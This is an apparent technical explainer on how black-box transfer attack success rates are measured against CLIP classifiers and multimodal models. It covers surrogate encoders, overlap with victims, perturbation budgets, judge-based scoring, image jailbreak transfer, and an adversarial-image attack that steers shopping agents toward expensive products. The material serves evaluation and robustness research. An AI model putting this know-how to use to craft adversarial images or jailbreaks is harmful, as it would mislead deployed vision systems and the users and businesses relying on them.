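# Measuring how often black-box transfer attacks succeed against zero-shot image classifiers and multimodal models

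## What a transfer rate is and how one is produced

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. An image that fools one model will often fool others, so an attacker can target a model whose inner workings are secret by making the image with an open model (the surrogate) and then submitting it to the secret one (the victim). Researchers call this a black-box transfer attack because the attacker sees only the victim's inputs and outputs. The transfer rate, or attack success rate (ASR), is the share of such images that succeed.

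*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" and included an early table of transfer rates. The researchers trained six small classifiers of handwritten digits, altered images to fool each one, and tested those images on the other five. On images made to fool one two-layer network, the error rate was 6.6% for a larger two-layer network and 21.1% for a simple linear classifier. The attack caused all of the larger network's errors, since that network had made none on the unaltered digits. It did not raise the linear classifier's error rate, which was already 21.2% on those digits.

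Errors carry over from one network to another because networks trained on similar data, towards similar goals, compute similar functions. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, show this with two networks that compute the same function using different internal representations. The first computes w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of image x and w is a set of weights. The second uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is an invertible matrix, and the weights Qᵀw, which cancel the effect of Q⁻¹. Adding a change δ to the image makes both networks output w·φ(x + δ), so the attack transfers perfectly. Adding a change δ to the internal representation instead shifts the first output by w·δ and the second by w·Qδ, which is usually quite different.

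Real networks are similar but not identical, and attacks transfer between them only some of the time. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) was an early attempt to measure how often. In its tests, a simple softmax classifier gave the same wrong label as the attacked network 54.6% of the time, and a classifier of a less similar type did so 16.0% of the time.

### CLIP and zero-shot classification

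An image encoder is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called its embedding. Many attacks use CLIP encoders as surrogates. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI built CLIP by training an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million captioned images. In each batch of N pairs, training raised the similarity between each image and its own caption and lowered the similarity of the N² − N wrong pairings. Pictures and sentences therefore share one embedding space, where a photo of a dog lies near the words "a photo of a dog".

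The measure of nearness is cosine similarity: the dot product of two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To classify an image, CLIP embeds a written description of every class and picks the closest, a rule that *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) states as:

predicted class = the i that maximises cos( image embedding, text embedding of description i )

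This is zero-shot classification, so called because the model needs no labelled training images for the classes in question. To get probabilities, CLIP multiplies the cosines by a learned scale and applies a softmax, which exponentiates each value and divides by the total. Radford and colleagues capped the scale at 100. With that scale and some invented cosines, a dog photo might fare as follows, before and after an attacker alters it to resemble a cat:

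| Description | Surrogate, original image | Surrogate, altered image | Victim, altered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a dog" | 0.27 (98.2%) | 0.23 (4.7%) | 0.25 (73.1%) |
| "a photo of a cat" | 0.23 (1.8%) | 0.26 (95.2%) | 0.24 (26.9%) |
| "a photo of a car" | 0.18 (under 0.1%) | 0.18 (under 0.1%) | 0.18 (under 0.1%) |

On the surrogate, shifts of 0.04 and 0.03 are enough to reverse the label. The victim is a different CLIP-type model with its own embeddings. For the same image, "dog" still has the highest cosine similarity there, by a small margin, so the attack scores zero.

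The written descriptions are also part of the victim classifier, so an evaluator who changes their template is attacking a different classifier. Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection, by 1.3 percentage points over the bare class name, and that averaging over 80 such templates added another 3.5 points.

### How an image reaches a language model

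A multimodal model here means a language model that also takes images and answers in text. *Semantic Consistency of Vision Tokens* (2026) describes the usual design as a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder produces one vector for each small patch of the image. The connector converts those vectors into the format of the language model's word embeddings, and the language model processes them alongside the prompt. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 turns an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patch vectors, then reduces them to 256 visual tokens by averaging.

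In this design the language model receives only the encoder's output, not the image's pixels. If an alteration makes the encoder's output for a photo of a harbour resemble its output for a photo of a birthday cake, the language model is likely to describe a cake.

Sometimes the surrogate and victim have the same encoder. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built the open model LLaVA by connecting CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder, which anyone can download, to a language model through a single trained matrix. They kept the encoder's weights frozen. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, list Flamingo, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 as other models built on CLIP encoders. Newer designs have moved away from using CLIP's public encoders unchanged. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL starts from the public weights of SigLIP-2, a relative of CLIP, but the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*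 (2025) describes training the encoder further, both alone and jointly with the rest of the model, so its weights no longer match the public ones. InternVL3 and Kimi-VL use the encoders InternViT and MoonViT, according to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026).

A small probe in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) shows how much this matters. Its attack succeeded 82% of the time on CLIP ViT-L/14, 52% on EVA-CLIP (a CLIP variant with a different training recipe), 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. The figures are rounded and preliminary, but their direction is what one would expect.

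Attackers can only guess what encoder a closed model uses, but there is indirect evidence that their attacks still work by disrupting it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, tested M-Attack on two OpenAI models, and it succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o and 94% on the reasoning model o1. Extended reasoning gave little or no protection. They suggest this may be because the reasoning works only on text and the two models have similar vision components.

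Not every image attack transfers this way. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce answers its makers trained it to refuse. Gupta and colleagues cite two independent studies from 2024 in which image jailbreaks failed to transfer between multimodal models. They argue that an image acts on the language model as a change to its internal representations, which transfers only when the two models' representations align. Plausibly, misreadings of a picture transfer between encoders but changes tuned to one language model do not, which would reconcile these failures with the 95%. If so, an evaluator can infer little about jailbreaks from a high transfer rate for false descriptions.

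### Transfer attacks and query attacks

In a transfer attack, the attacker finishes the image before sending anything to the victim. In a query attack, the attacker repeatedly submits an image to the victim, reads the response and adjusts the image. *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), distinguishes the two by whether the attacker has interactive access to the victim. An attacker with such access may get back only a label, the confidence scores for a few top classes, or the scores for every class. Hybrid attacks use both a surrogate and queries.

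Transfer attacks need fewer queries to the target model than query attacks do, so they are less likely to be noticed. In one comparison of query attacks, Suya and colleagues set the limit at 100,000 queries, a number that a commercial provider would probably notice. Huang and colleagues consider transfer attacks more practical for that reason. A transfer rate therefore measures success on the first attempt. If an evaluator submits ten versions of an image and keeps the one that worked, the result is no longer a transfer rate in this sense.

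Published work does not always separate transfer attacks from attacks that use feedback from the victim model. Li and colleagues used a different step size (how far the pixels move at each round of optimisation) for Claude 3.5 Sonnet than for their other victims, and reported a success rate of 29%, compared with 26% at the usual setting. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, chose three settings of their attack by testing values on the same commercial models that appear in their main results. The victims' feedback influenced these settings, although it was not used to optimise any individual image. An attacker without access to the victims could not have tuned the attack this way and would probably do somewhat worse.

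### The formula and the choices inside it

The arithmetic is a plain average:

rate = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ

Here N is the number of images and sᵢ is 1 if image i counts as a success, 0 if not. All the difficulty is in sᵢ. For an attack with a chosen target it expands to:

sᵢ = S( V(xᵢ + δᵢ, p), tᵢ ), with no pixel change in δᵢ larger than ε

The attacker uses the surrogates to find a change δᵢ and adds it to the source image xᵢ. The victim V takes the result with a prompt p and answers. A scoring rule S compares the answer with the target tᵢ and returns 1 or 0. (An untargeted attack has no tᵢ; any wrong answer will do.) Somebody has to choose each of these, and the choices differ even between papers that follow much the same protocol:

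| Choice | Li and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | Three versions of CLIP | Three versions of CLIP, plus InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 |
| Perturbation budget (ε) | 16/255 | 16/255 |
| Source images | From a 2017 competition set | From the same set |
| Target | An image with hand-written keywords | A random image from the MSCOCO photo collection |
| Victim version | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and others | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and others |
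| Prompt | A request for a caption | "Describe this image, no longer than 25 words" |
| Scoring rule | Judge score above 0.3; separately, keyword matches | Judge score of 0.5 or more |
| Denominator (N) | 100 in the main test | 1,000 |

M-Attack had a 95% success rate against GPT-4o in its own paper, but only 28.5% against GPT-5.5 when Jia and colleagues reran it. The rerun also used more surrogates, ten times as many images and a higher threshold for success, so the drop doesn't show how much more robust the newer model is. GPT-5.5 was still vulnerable, since Jia and colleagues' own attack succeeded 69.6% of the time under the same conditions as the rerun. In August 2026 they tried their attack on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and got 61.4%.

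The denominator, N, deserves the same suspicion because the choice of which cases to count can change the rate without any change in the attack. N might include images that the victim got wrong even before the attack, as with the linear digit classifier of 2013. It might also exclude cases where the victim refused to answer.

### One image from start to finish

Suppose the source image is a photograph of a harbour, resized to 224 × 224 pixels, and the target image shows a child eating cake. The evaluator has written the keywords "kid", "eating" and "cake" for the target.

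The surrogates embed both pictures. An optimisation program then adjusts the harbour photo over some 300 rounds to bring its embeddings closer to those of the cake photo. The budget of 16/255 applies throughout, so a pixel with a brightness of 120 can end up anywhere between 104 and 136. A person still sees a harbour in the picture. None of these steps uses the victim model.

The evaluator submits the altered photo to the victim with the fixed prompt and saves the answer. Suppose the answer is "A child sits at a table in front of a birthday cake." The evaluator also has the victim describe the real target image so that the judge can compare the answer with that description.

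A language model then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Both concern a child and a cake, so the score would most likely exceed 0.5, giving sᵢ = 1. Keyword matching, which here accepts words of similar meaning, finds two of the three keywords, "kid" and "cake", but not "eating". The answer therefore passes if the rule requires half of the keywords and fails if it requires all of them. The evaluator repeats this for every image and averages the results.

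Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 100 images with a budget of 16/255. The judge counted 95% of the responses as successes, but only 13% of them contained every keyword. The judge was told to ignore fine detail, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success, while under the strict keyword rule a response fails if a single keyword is missing.

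## Choosing surrogates that do not overlap with the victim

Attacks tend to transfer more often when the surrogate has more in common with the victim. Sometimes the victim contains an exact copy of the surrogate, so the attacker can inspect a large part of a model that is meant to be hidden. In other cases, two companies trained the models separately and the attacker knows almost nothing about the victim. Researchers have called both situations "black-box", so an evaluator needs to find out what the two models share before interpreting a transfer rate.

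### Five kinds of overlap

| What the surrogate and victim share | Example | Is the attack still black-box? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder weights | A CLIP surrogate, and a LLaVA victim with the same frozen CLIP encoder | Only in part |
| Architecture | Two encoders of the same design, trained on different images | Yes |
| Training data | Two of OpenAI's CLIP encoders, of different sizes | Yes |
| Training objective | Two encoders that both learned to match images with captions | Yes |
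| Settings tuned on the victim's responses | A set of surrogates chosen because it worked on GPT-4o | Yes, but it is not a pure transfer attack |

The last column uses the definition from Suya and colleagues, who call an attack black-box if the attacker has no direct access to the victim's parameters, even if the attacker knows a good deal about its architecture, training data and training process. An attack whose surrogate shares encoder weights with the victim is not black-box by this definition, because the attacker has direct access to some of the victim's parameters.

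Suya and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's data as well as by query access. They consider how closely the data match the victim's training data and whether there are enough data to train a useful model. An attacker who downloads a ready-made surrogate may have no other data, so Suya and colleagues treat the surrogate's training data as the attacker's. Downloading a model trained on the same data as the victim therefore counts as complete overlap.

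Researchers have studied transfer attacks most often with complete overlap between the surrogate's and victim's training data. Suya and colleagues think limited overlap is more realistic, since attackers can collect similar images from the internet but can rarely sample from a company's private training set. They cite a study in which attacks did much worse without overlap. Many published transfer rates for image classifiers are therefore probably too high.

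Some attackers query the victim and use its answers to pick a surrogate or to decide how much weight each surrogate gets. This tuning does not give them access to the victim's parameters. Suya and colleagues class such attacks as hybrid.

### How much each kind of overlap helps

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, made attacks on one open encoder and tested them on others, using 1,000 images. Most of these encoders are vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into square patches. In "ViT-B/32", for example, B stands for the base size and 32 is the width of each patch in pixels.

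The table gives their transfer scores for two of OpenAI's CLIP encoders. A higher score means the attack transferred better to the tested encoder's embeddings.

| Surrogate | What it shares with the encoder under test | Score on CLIP B/16 | Score on CLIP B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP of the same design, trained on the public LAION images | Architecture and objective | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| OpenAI's CLIP of the same size, with the other patch width | Data and objective | 0.55 | 0.37 |
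| OpenAI's larger CLIP L/14 | Data and objective | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| DINOv2 (three sizes), trained without captions | Neither data nor objective | 0.31–0.41 | 0.30–0.32 |

On CLIP B/32, only the surrogate with the same patch width did well. Sharing OpenAI's training data hardly helped there, since the two other CLIP surrogates scored only slightly above DINOv2. On CLIP B/16, patch width mattered much less. An evaluator who rules out shared weights and data could therefore still choose a surrogate whose attacks transfer unusually well to the victim.

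### Victims that contain the surrogate

LLaVA is the clearest case of shared weights. Its language model receives W·E(x), where E is the frozen CLIP encoder and W is the trained matrix that connects the two. An attacker who has downloaded E can look for a change δ that makes E(x + δ) close to E(t), where t is the target image. The remaining gap in what the language model receives is limited:

‖W·E(x + δ) − W·E(t)‖ ≤ ‖W‖ × ‖E(x + δ) − E(t)‖

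Here ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. If the attacker matched the encoder's output for the target image perfectly, the language model would receive the same input as it does for that image, whatever W is. The attacker doesn't need to know W or anything about the language model.

An attack whose surrogate overlaps with the victim is close to a white-box attack, but it still involves some guesswork. For instance, M-Attack matches a single summary vector for the image, while LLaVA passes a vector for every patch to its language model. Two images can have similar summary vectors and still differ in many of their patches.

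An evaluator should therefore look up the encoder of every victim. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, list the encoders of many older open models. The table adds the newer ones mentioned earlier:

| Victim | Image encoder |
|---|---|
| LLaVA and LLaVA 1.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
| BLIP-2 | CLIP ViT-L/14 or EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 |
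| MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 |
| CogVLM | EVA2-CLIP-E |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | OpenCLIP ViT-G/14 |
| Qwen3-VL | SigLIP-2, trained further |
| InternVL3 | InternViT |
| Kimi-VL | MoonViT |
| GPT, Claude and Gemini models | Not public |

Such lists are a starting point, but the evaluator still needs to check the files. For example, Schaeffer and colleagues list two encoders for BLIP-2, but Zhao and colleagues found that all the versions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face use the same encoder.

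Names of surrogates can be misleading too. Zhao and colleagues use "CLIP-G/14" for a model whose file name contains "bigG-14", while *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for a different model, "g-14". This matters for a victim like Qwen-VL-Chat, whose encoder is also an OpenCLIP "G/14". That encoder might have started from one of these surrogates' weights, and the short name doesn't identify which one.

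### A small probe of different encoders

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* describes an attack on shopping agents, AI systems that buy things for a user. A merchant slightly alters the picture of an expensive product, and the attack succeeds if an agent told to buy the cheapest item picks the expensive one. The attack used Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.6 as surrogates, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

The preliminary encoder probe mentioned earlier used this attack. Its success rate fell from 82% on the CLIP reference to between 52% (EVA-CLIP) and 39% (InternViT) on other encoders. These figures also call for caution because the 82% matches the attack's white-box rate on Mobile-Agent-v2, an agent built on Qwen-VL-Chat. If the reference is that same result, its label is doubtful, because Schaeffer and colleagues list Qwen-VL-Chat with an OpenCLIP G/14 encoder. The drop of 30 to 43 points would then reflect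 both a change of encoder and the loss of white-box access. The probe is still reasonable evidence that success falls sharply outside the surrogate's own family, but the exact differences are less reliable.

The attack's results on closed models were similar to its result on InternViT. It succeeded 41% of the time on GPT-4o, 39% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 35% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 13% of the time with Qwen-VL as the only surrogate and 16% with LLaVA-1.6, but 41% with both. Adding MiniGPT-4 raised the rate only to 43%, and then adding InternVL raised it to 45%.

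### Surrogates chosen for their results on the victim

Even when a surrogate shares no weights with the victim, the researchers may have chosen it because it worked on that victim. Zhao and colleagues are unusually open about how they chose the surrogates for M-Attack-V2, their improved version of M-Attack. They began with a pool of CLIP, DINOv2 and BLIP-2 encoders and dropped two that transferred poorly to the others. That step involved only open models. They then tested pairs of surrogates on three commercial models:

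| Pair of surrogates | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two DINOv2 encoders, 14-pixel patches | 91% | 5% | 81% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 14-pixel patches | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 16-pixel patches | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 32-pixel patches | 79% | 70% | 59% |

The pair with 32-pixel patches was by far the most successful against Claude 3.7 and the least successful against both other victims. Claude 3.7 would have seemed almost immune in a test that used only the 14-pixel CLIP pair, and nearly as vulnerable as GPT-4o in one that used only the 32-pixel pair.

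Claude 3.7 behaved much like CLIP B/32 did in the tests on open encoders, where only a surrogate with 32-pixel patches did well against it. Claude's encoder may also use large patches, but Anthropic has not published the design.

Zhao and colleagues built on the 32-pixel pair, partly because of its strong results on Claude. They compared six sets of four surrogates on the same three victims and kept the set they considered most balanced. That set scored 99% on GPT-4o, 67% on Claude 3.7 and 97% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

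Choosing the surrogate set that scores highest against the victims can make the reported success rate too high for two reasons. First, the highest score may be partly luck. If six sets all have a true success rate of 65% and an evaluator tries each on a separate sample of 100 images, the best of the six will score about 71% on average. Second, the chosen set may suit those particular victims and do worse on others, which testing more images will not fix.

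Luck probably played a small part in the last step, since the chosen set averaged 88% over the three victims, compared with 86% for all six sets. The earlier decision to include the 32-pixel pair mattered much more. An attacker who picked one of the four pairs at random would have averaged only 24% on Claude 3.7. But an attacker could have learned from open encoders alone that mixing patch widths helps. All six sets contained the 32-pixel pair and scored between 59% and 73% on Claude 3.7, so a careful attacker without access to Claude might have come close to the published result.

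The remedy is to test the finished attack on victims that played no part in designing it. Zhao and colleagues did much of this by running their chosen set on six later models:

| Later victim | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% |

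These figures are better evidence about unfamiliar models than the 99% on GPT-4o. The success rate on OpenAI's models fell from 99% to 60%, probably because the newer models are harder to attack, and not necessarily because the surrogates fitted GPT-4o too closely. M-Attack's success rate fell even further, from the 95% in its own paper to 40%.

However, Zhao and colleagues also tried four step sizes on every model in the table except Claude Sonnet 5.5, so five of the six models were not entirely held out. They justify their final choice partly by its results on Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The choice of step size probably made little difference on GPT-6 Astra, where the attack success rate stayed between 64% and 70% at all four step sizes.

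### How close two models must be for a jailbreak to transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues directly tested how similar two models have to be for an attack to transfer between them. They used more than 40 open multimodal models, 18 of which they built themselves. Most came from Prismatic, a collection that combines different encoders, language models and training recipes, so they could vary one factor at a time.

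For their jailbreak, they adjusted an image until the attacked model was likely to give harmful answers to a whole set of harmful requests. Claude 3 Opus then scored how harmful and useful the answers were. The image always worked on the attacked model.

It almost never worked on any other model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model. Attacking eight models at once didn't help either: the image jailbroke all eight and none of the models outside the group. The researchers then tried pairs of models that were closer and closer to identical:

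| Relation between the attacked model and the new one | Result on the new model |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights, but extra training data | Score rose from about 15% to 40–60% |
| Same model after three passes through the training data instead of one | About 40%, against 30% with no attack |
| Same starting weights, but the connector trained by itself first | No transfer |
| Eight close relatives of the new model, attacked together | Close to the maximum, except when the new model's connector had been trained by itself first |

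For comparison, the score on the attacked model itself was about 87.5%. Just training the same model further undid most of the attack. Schaeffer and colleagues say that serious efforts largely failed to find transferable image jailbreaks, but they don't claim that such jailbreaks are impossible.

This is consistent with the argument about LLaVA, because attacks that make a model misread a picture can transfer even when jailbreaks do not. Any connector trained with the shared encoder will pass on a false resemblance in the encoder's output, but a jailbreak also depends on how the connector translates that output.

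Gupta and colleagues found evidence that the connector hinders transfer. None of the pairs of multimodal models they compared had similar internal representations just after the connector. When they optimised a jailbreak directly on the representation at that point, leaving out the encoder and connector, it did transfer to other models.

Schaeffer and colleagues had no exact definition of "highly similar", and Gupta and colleagues tried two ways to measure it. One was the average cosine similarity between two models' representations of the same inputs. This was above 0.9 for 13 fine-tuned versions of one language model, and attacks on their internal representations transferred well. It was below 0.05 for language models from different developers, and the attacks mostly failed between them.

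The second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another. It separated the two groups less well, because some unrelated pairs scored as high as 0.99. Both measures require access to the internals of the two models, so an evaluator cannot use them on a closed victim.

What counts as overlap therefore depends on the attack. For attacks that induce false descriptions, the evaluator should mainly compare encoders. For jailbreaks, the evaluator should also compare connectors and training histories, because a shared encoder alone is weak evidence of overlap.

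### When overlap is realistic

Removing overlap arguably makes the test artificial, because developers often build products on public models and a real attacker will download the same files. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* includes two agents built on public models, Mobile-Agent-v2 (on Qwen-VL-Chat) and AppAgent (on LLaVA-1.6). The attack succeeded 82% of the time on Mobile-Agent-v2 and 79% on AppAgent, compared with 4% for unaltered images.

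This is a good objection for systems built on public weights. If a company uses a public encoder unchanged, the near-white-box rate is the right estimate of how often a well-informed attacker could succeed, and a rate from unrelated surrogates would be too low. The objection doesn't justify applying that rate to closed models, where the same attack succeeded about half as often. An evaluator can report both rates, as long as each is clearly labeled.

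It may be impossible to avoid overlap. Gupta and colleagues point out that modern models all train on some approximation of the entire internet. They also cite research suggesting that models' internal representations become more alike as they grow. For a closed model, the evaluator should normally record training-data overlap as "unknown" rather than "none".

### A procedure for evaluators

Before running any attack, the evaluator should list the exact file name of each surrogate and the encoder of each victim, and note what they share. Nie and colleagues' results show why it's worth keeping the levels apart. They tested M-Attack and their own O-Attack on 24 victims, using the same three CLIP surrogates for both. Some of their victims would fit into an overlap table like this:

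| Victim | Encoder | Known overlap with the surrogates | M-Attack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA v1.6 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Training data and objective | 73.9% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | SigLIP-2, trained further | Similar objective | 57.8% | 88.3% |
| InternVL 3.5 | InternViT | None established | 61.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.3 | Not public | Unknown | 29–43% | 77–86% |

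Testing M-Attack only on LLaVA would have overestimated its success on the four closed models by a factor of about two. The difference is smaller for O-Attack, and Nie and colleagues conclude that O-Attack doesn't depend on a close match between the surrogates and the victim. Its 90.4% success rate on InternVL 3.5 supports this conclusion, but the rate fell to 49.2% on Seed 2.0, the most resistant of the 24 models.

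The evaluator should divide the victims into two groups, one for development and one for the final test. The evaluator can use the development victims to choose surrogates, step sizes and any other settings, but should fix them all before sending the first image to a test victim. If a result on a test victim later leads to a change in the attack, that victim belongs in the development group from then on.

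Dividing the victims by company is safer than dividing them by version. GPT-4o and o1 probably have similar vision components, so tuning an attack on one would likely help against the other. Newer models from the same company may also inherit these components.

Adding surrogates can create new overlap, so the evaluator should update the table whenever the set changes. Zhao and colleagues added DINOv2 and the small multimodal model InternVL3-1B to M-Attack-V2's surrogates, which raised its success rate on the three GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 points. The improvement against these closed models is real, but the new set overlaps with InternVL victims, so they no longer provide a clean test of it.

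Evaluators should report a separate success rate for each level of overlap and list the development victims separately. A single average over all victims would depend on how many of each kind the evaluator included. With M-Attack, for example, adding more LLaVA-type models would raise the average without any change in the attack.

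## Setting the perturbation budget and checking whether people can see it

After choosing the surrogates, the evaluator sets the perturbation budget, which limits how much the attack may alter the image. A larger budget generally raises the transfer rate, but with no limit the test would be meaningless, because the attacker could submit the target image. The usual limit is 16/255, which researchers often describe as imperceptible, though tests on people only partly support that description.

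### Measuring the size of a change

A digital colour image is a list of numbers giving the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. If δ is the list of changes an attack makes to those numbers, three norms summarise its size:

L∞ = the largest |δⱼ|

L1 = Σ |δⱼ|

L2 = √( Σ δⱼ² )

The budget ε is a limit on L∞. Because L1 and L2 grow with the size of the image, Li and colleagues divide L1 by the pixel count and L2 by the square root of that count. The normalised L1 is the average change, and the normalised L2 is an average that gives more weight to large changes.

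An invented image with only four brightness values shows how the norms differ:

| Changes to the four values | L∞ | L1 | L2 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 0, 0, 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 16, −16, 16, −16 | 16 | 64 | 32 | 16 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 |

A budget of 16/255 allows all three sets of changes because it lets each value change by up to 16, however many values change.

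For a single brightness value of 120, the common budgets work out as follows:

| Budget | Share of the full scale | Where a value of 120 can end up | Largest gap between two neighbours that were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1.6% | 116–124 | 8 |
| 8/255 | 3.1% | 112–128 | 16 |
| 16/255 | 6.3% | 104–136 | 32 |

The limit applies to each colour channel separately. At 16/255, a grey pixel with values (120, 120, 120) can become (136, 104, 136), a dull purple. A change like this to one pixel would be hard to notice in a photo of a forest, but similar changes across a patch of plain white wall would be easier to see.

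### Why equal budgets can look different

Attacks with the same budget can change an image by different amounts. At a budget of 16/255, or about 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1, Li and colleagues measured an average change of 0.030 for M-Attack, 0.048 for an earlier attack, AnyAttack, and 0.059 for another, SSA-CWA. SSA-CWA therefore changed almost every value by close to the limit, while M-Attack's average change was about half as large.

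The same comparison includes AdvDiffVLM, an attack that uses an image-generating diffusion model. Its average change is 0.064, slightly more than 16/255 (about 0.063), so some of its changes must have exceeded 16/255, which the nominal budget alone would not have shown.

The location of the changes matters as well. Structural similarity (SSIM) takes some account of it by comparing small patches of the two images:

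SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / [ (μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂) ]

Here μₓ and μᵧ are the average brightness of the two patches, σₓ² and σᵧ² are their variances, σₓᵧ is their covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants. Identical patches score 1.

Suppose an attack randomly adds or subtracts 16 at every pixel. In a patch of clear sky, where brightness has a standard deviation of 2, SSIM falls to about 0.21. In a patch of grass with a standard deviation of 40, it stays at about 0.93. Halving the change to 8 gives 0.51 for the sky and 0.98 for the grass. People also notice noise more easily on smooth surfaces, so source images with a lot of sky will make any attack look more visible.

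### Resizing before or after the attack

Li and colleagues shrank their source photos to 224 × 224 pixels before the attack, so their budget applies to the small images and isn't equivalent to the same budget on full-size photos.

When a victim model shrinks a 1,792 × 1,792 photo to 224 × 224 by averaging 8 × 8 blocks of pixels, it also averages the attack's changes. If the attack randomly adds or subtracts 16 at each pixel, the 64 changes in each block mostly cancel out, leaving a typical change of 16/√64 = 2. To keep the full 16, the attacker must shift all 64 pixels in the same direction. This replaces fine speckle with blotches eight pixels wide, which may be easier to see. Enlarging a change made at 224 × 224 would produce similar blotches.

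An attack success rate measured on 224 × 224 files applies to attackers who can submit files that small. It may not hold for a marketplace that requires large product photos, or for a platform that resizes or compresses uploads. Display size also affects what people notice, since speckle that disappears in a thumbnail can be obvious when the same file fills a screen.

### Success rates at different budgets

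Three groups of researchers have published success rates at several budgets. Li and colleagues tested M-Attack, Nie and colleagues tested O-Attack on six commercial models, and Zhao and colleagues tested M-Attack-V2:

| Attack and victim | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack on GPT-4o | 26% | 82% | – | 95% |
| M-Attack on Gemini 2.0 | 11% | 46% | – | 78% |
| M-Attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 5% | – | 29% |
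| O-Attack, average of six models | – | 47.7% | 67.3% | 81.4% |
| M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | – | 68% |
| M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | – | 64% |
| M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | – | 58% |
| M-Attack-V2 on Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | – | 94% |
| M-Attack-V2 on Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | – | 100% |

Results are best compared within a row, because scoring differed between the papers. Nie and colleagues required a judge score above 0.5 for a success, while the other two groups required one above 0.3. Results at the same budget can also vary within one paper. In Zhao and colleagues' main test at 16/255, M-Attack-V2's success rate on GPT-6 Luna was 18 points higher than in this budget test.

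Every success rate rises with the perturbation budget, but the large increases come at different budgets for different models. Doubling the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 raised the success rate by 56 percentage points on GPT-4o but only 4 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Doubling it again to 16/255 added 13 points on GPT-4o and 24 on Claude. Testing only at 16/255 can also hide large differences between models. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 look almost equally vulnerable at that budget, but at 4/255 the attack succeeded nearly three times as often on Grok.

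The budget can even reverse the ranking of victim models. When Nie and colleagues ran M-Attack on their six models, it succeeded least often against Kimi K2.5 at 8/255 (2%) and most often against the same model at 16/255 (49.5%). The 8/255 figures seem to come from fewer images, but a reversal that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Perceptual measures and their limits

*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares untargeted attacks on ordinary image classifiers using nine measures of image quality. These include MS-SSIM, which repeats the SSIM comparison at several scales; LPIPS, which runs the original and altered images through a trained neural network and measures how much the network's internal responses differ; and NIQE, which estimates how natural an image looks without comparing it to the original.

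These are some of their results on 1,000 images, all at 16/255:

| Attack | Success rate | MS-SSIM (1 = identical) | LPIPS (0 = identical) | NIQE (lower = more natural) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32% | 0.953 | 0.155 | 8.3 |
| MI-FGSM | 43% | 0.923 | 0.289 | 13.1 |
| MDCSMI | 47% | 0.903 | 0.343 | 23.7 |
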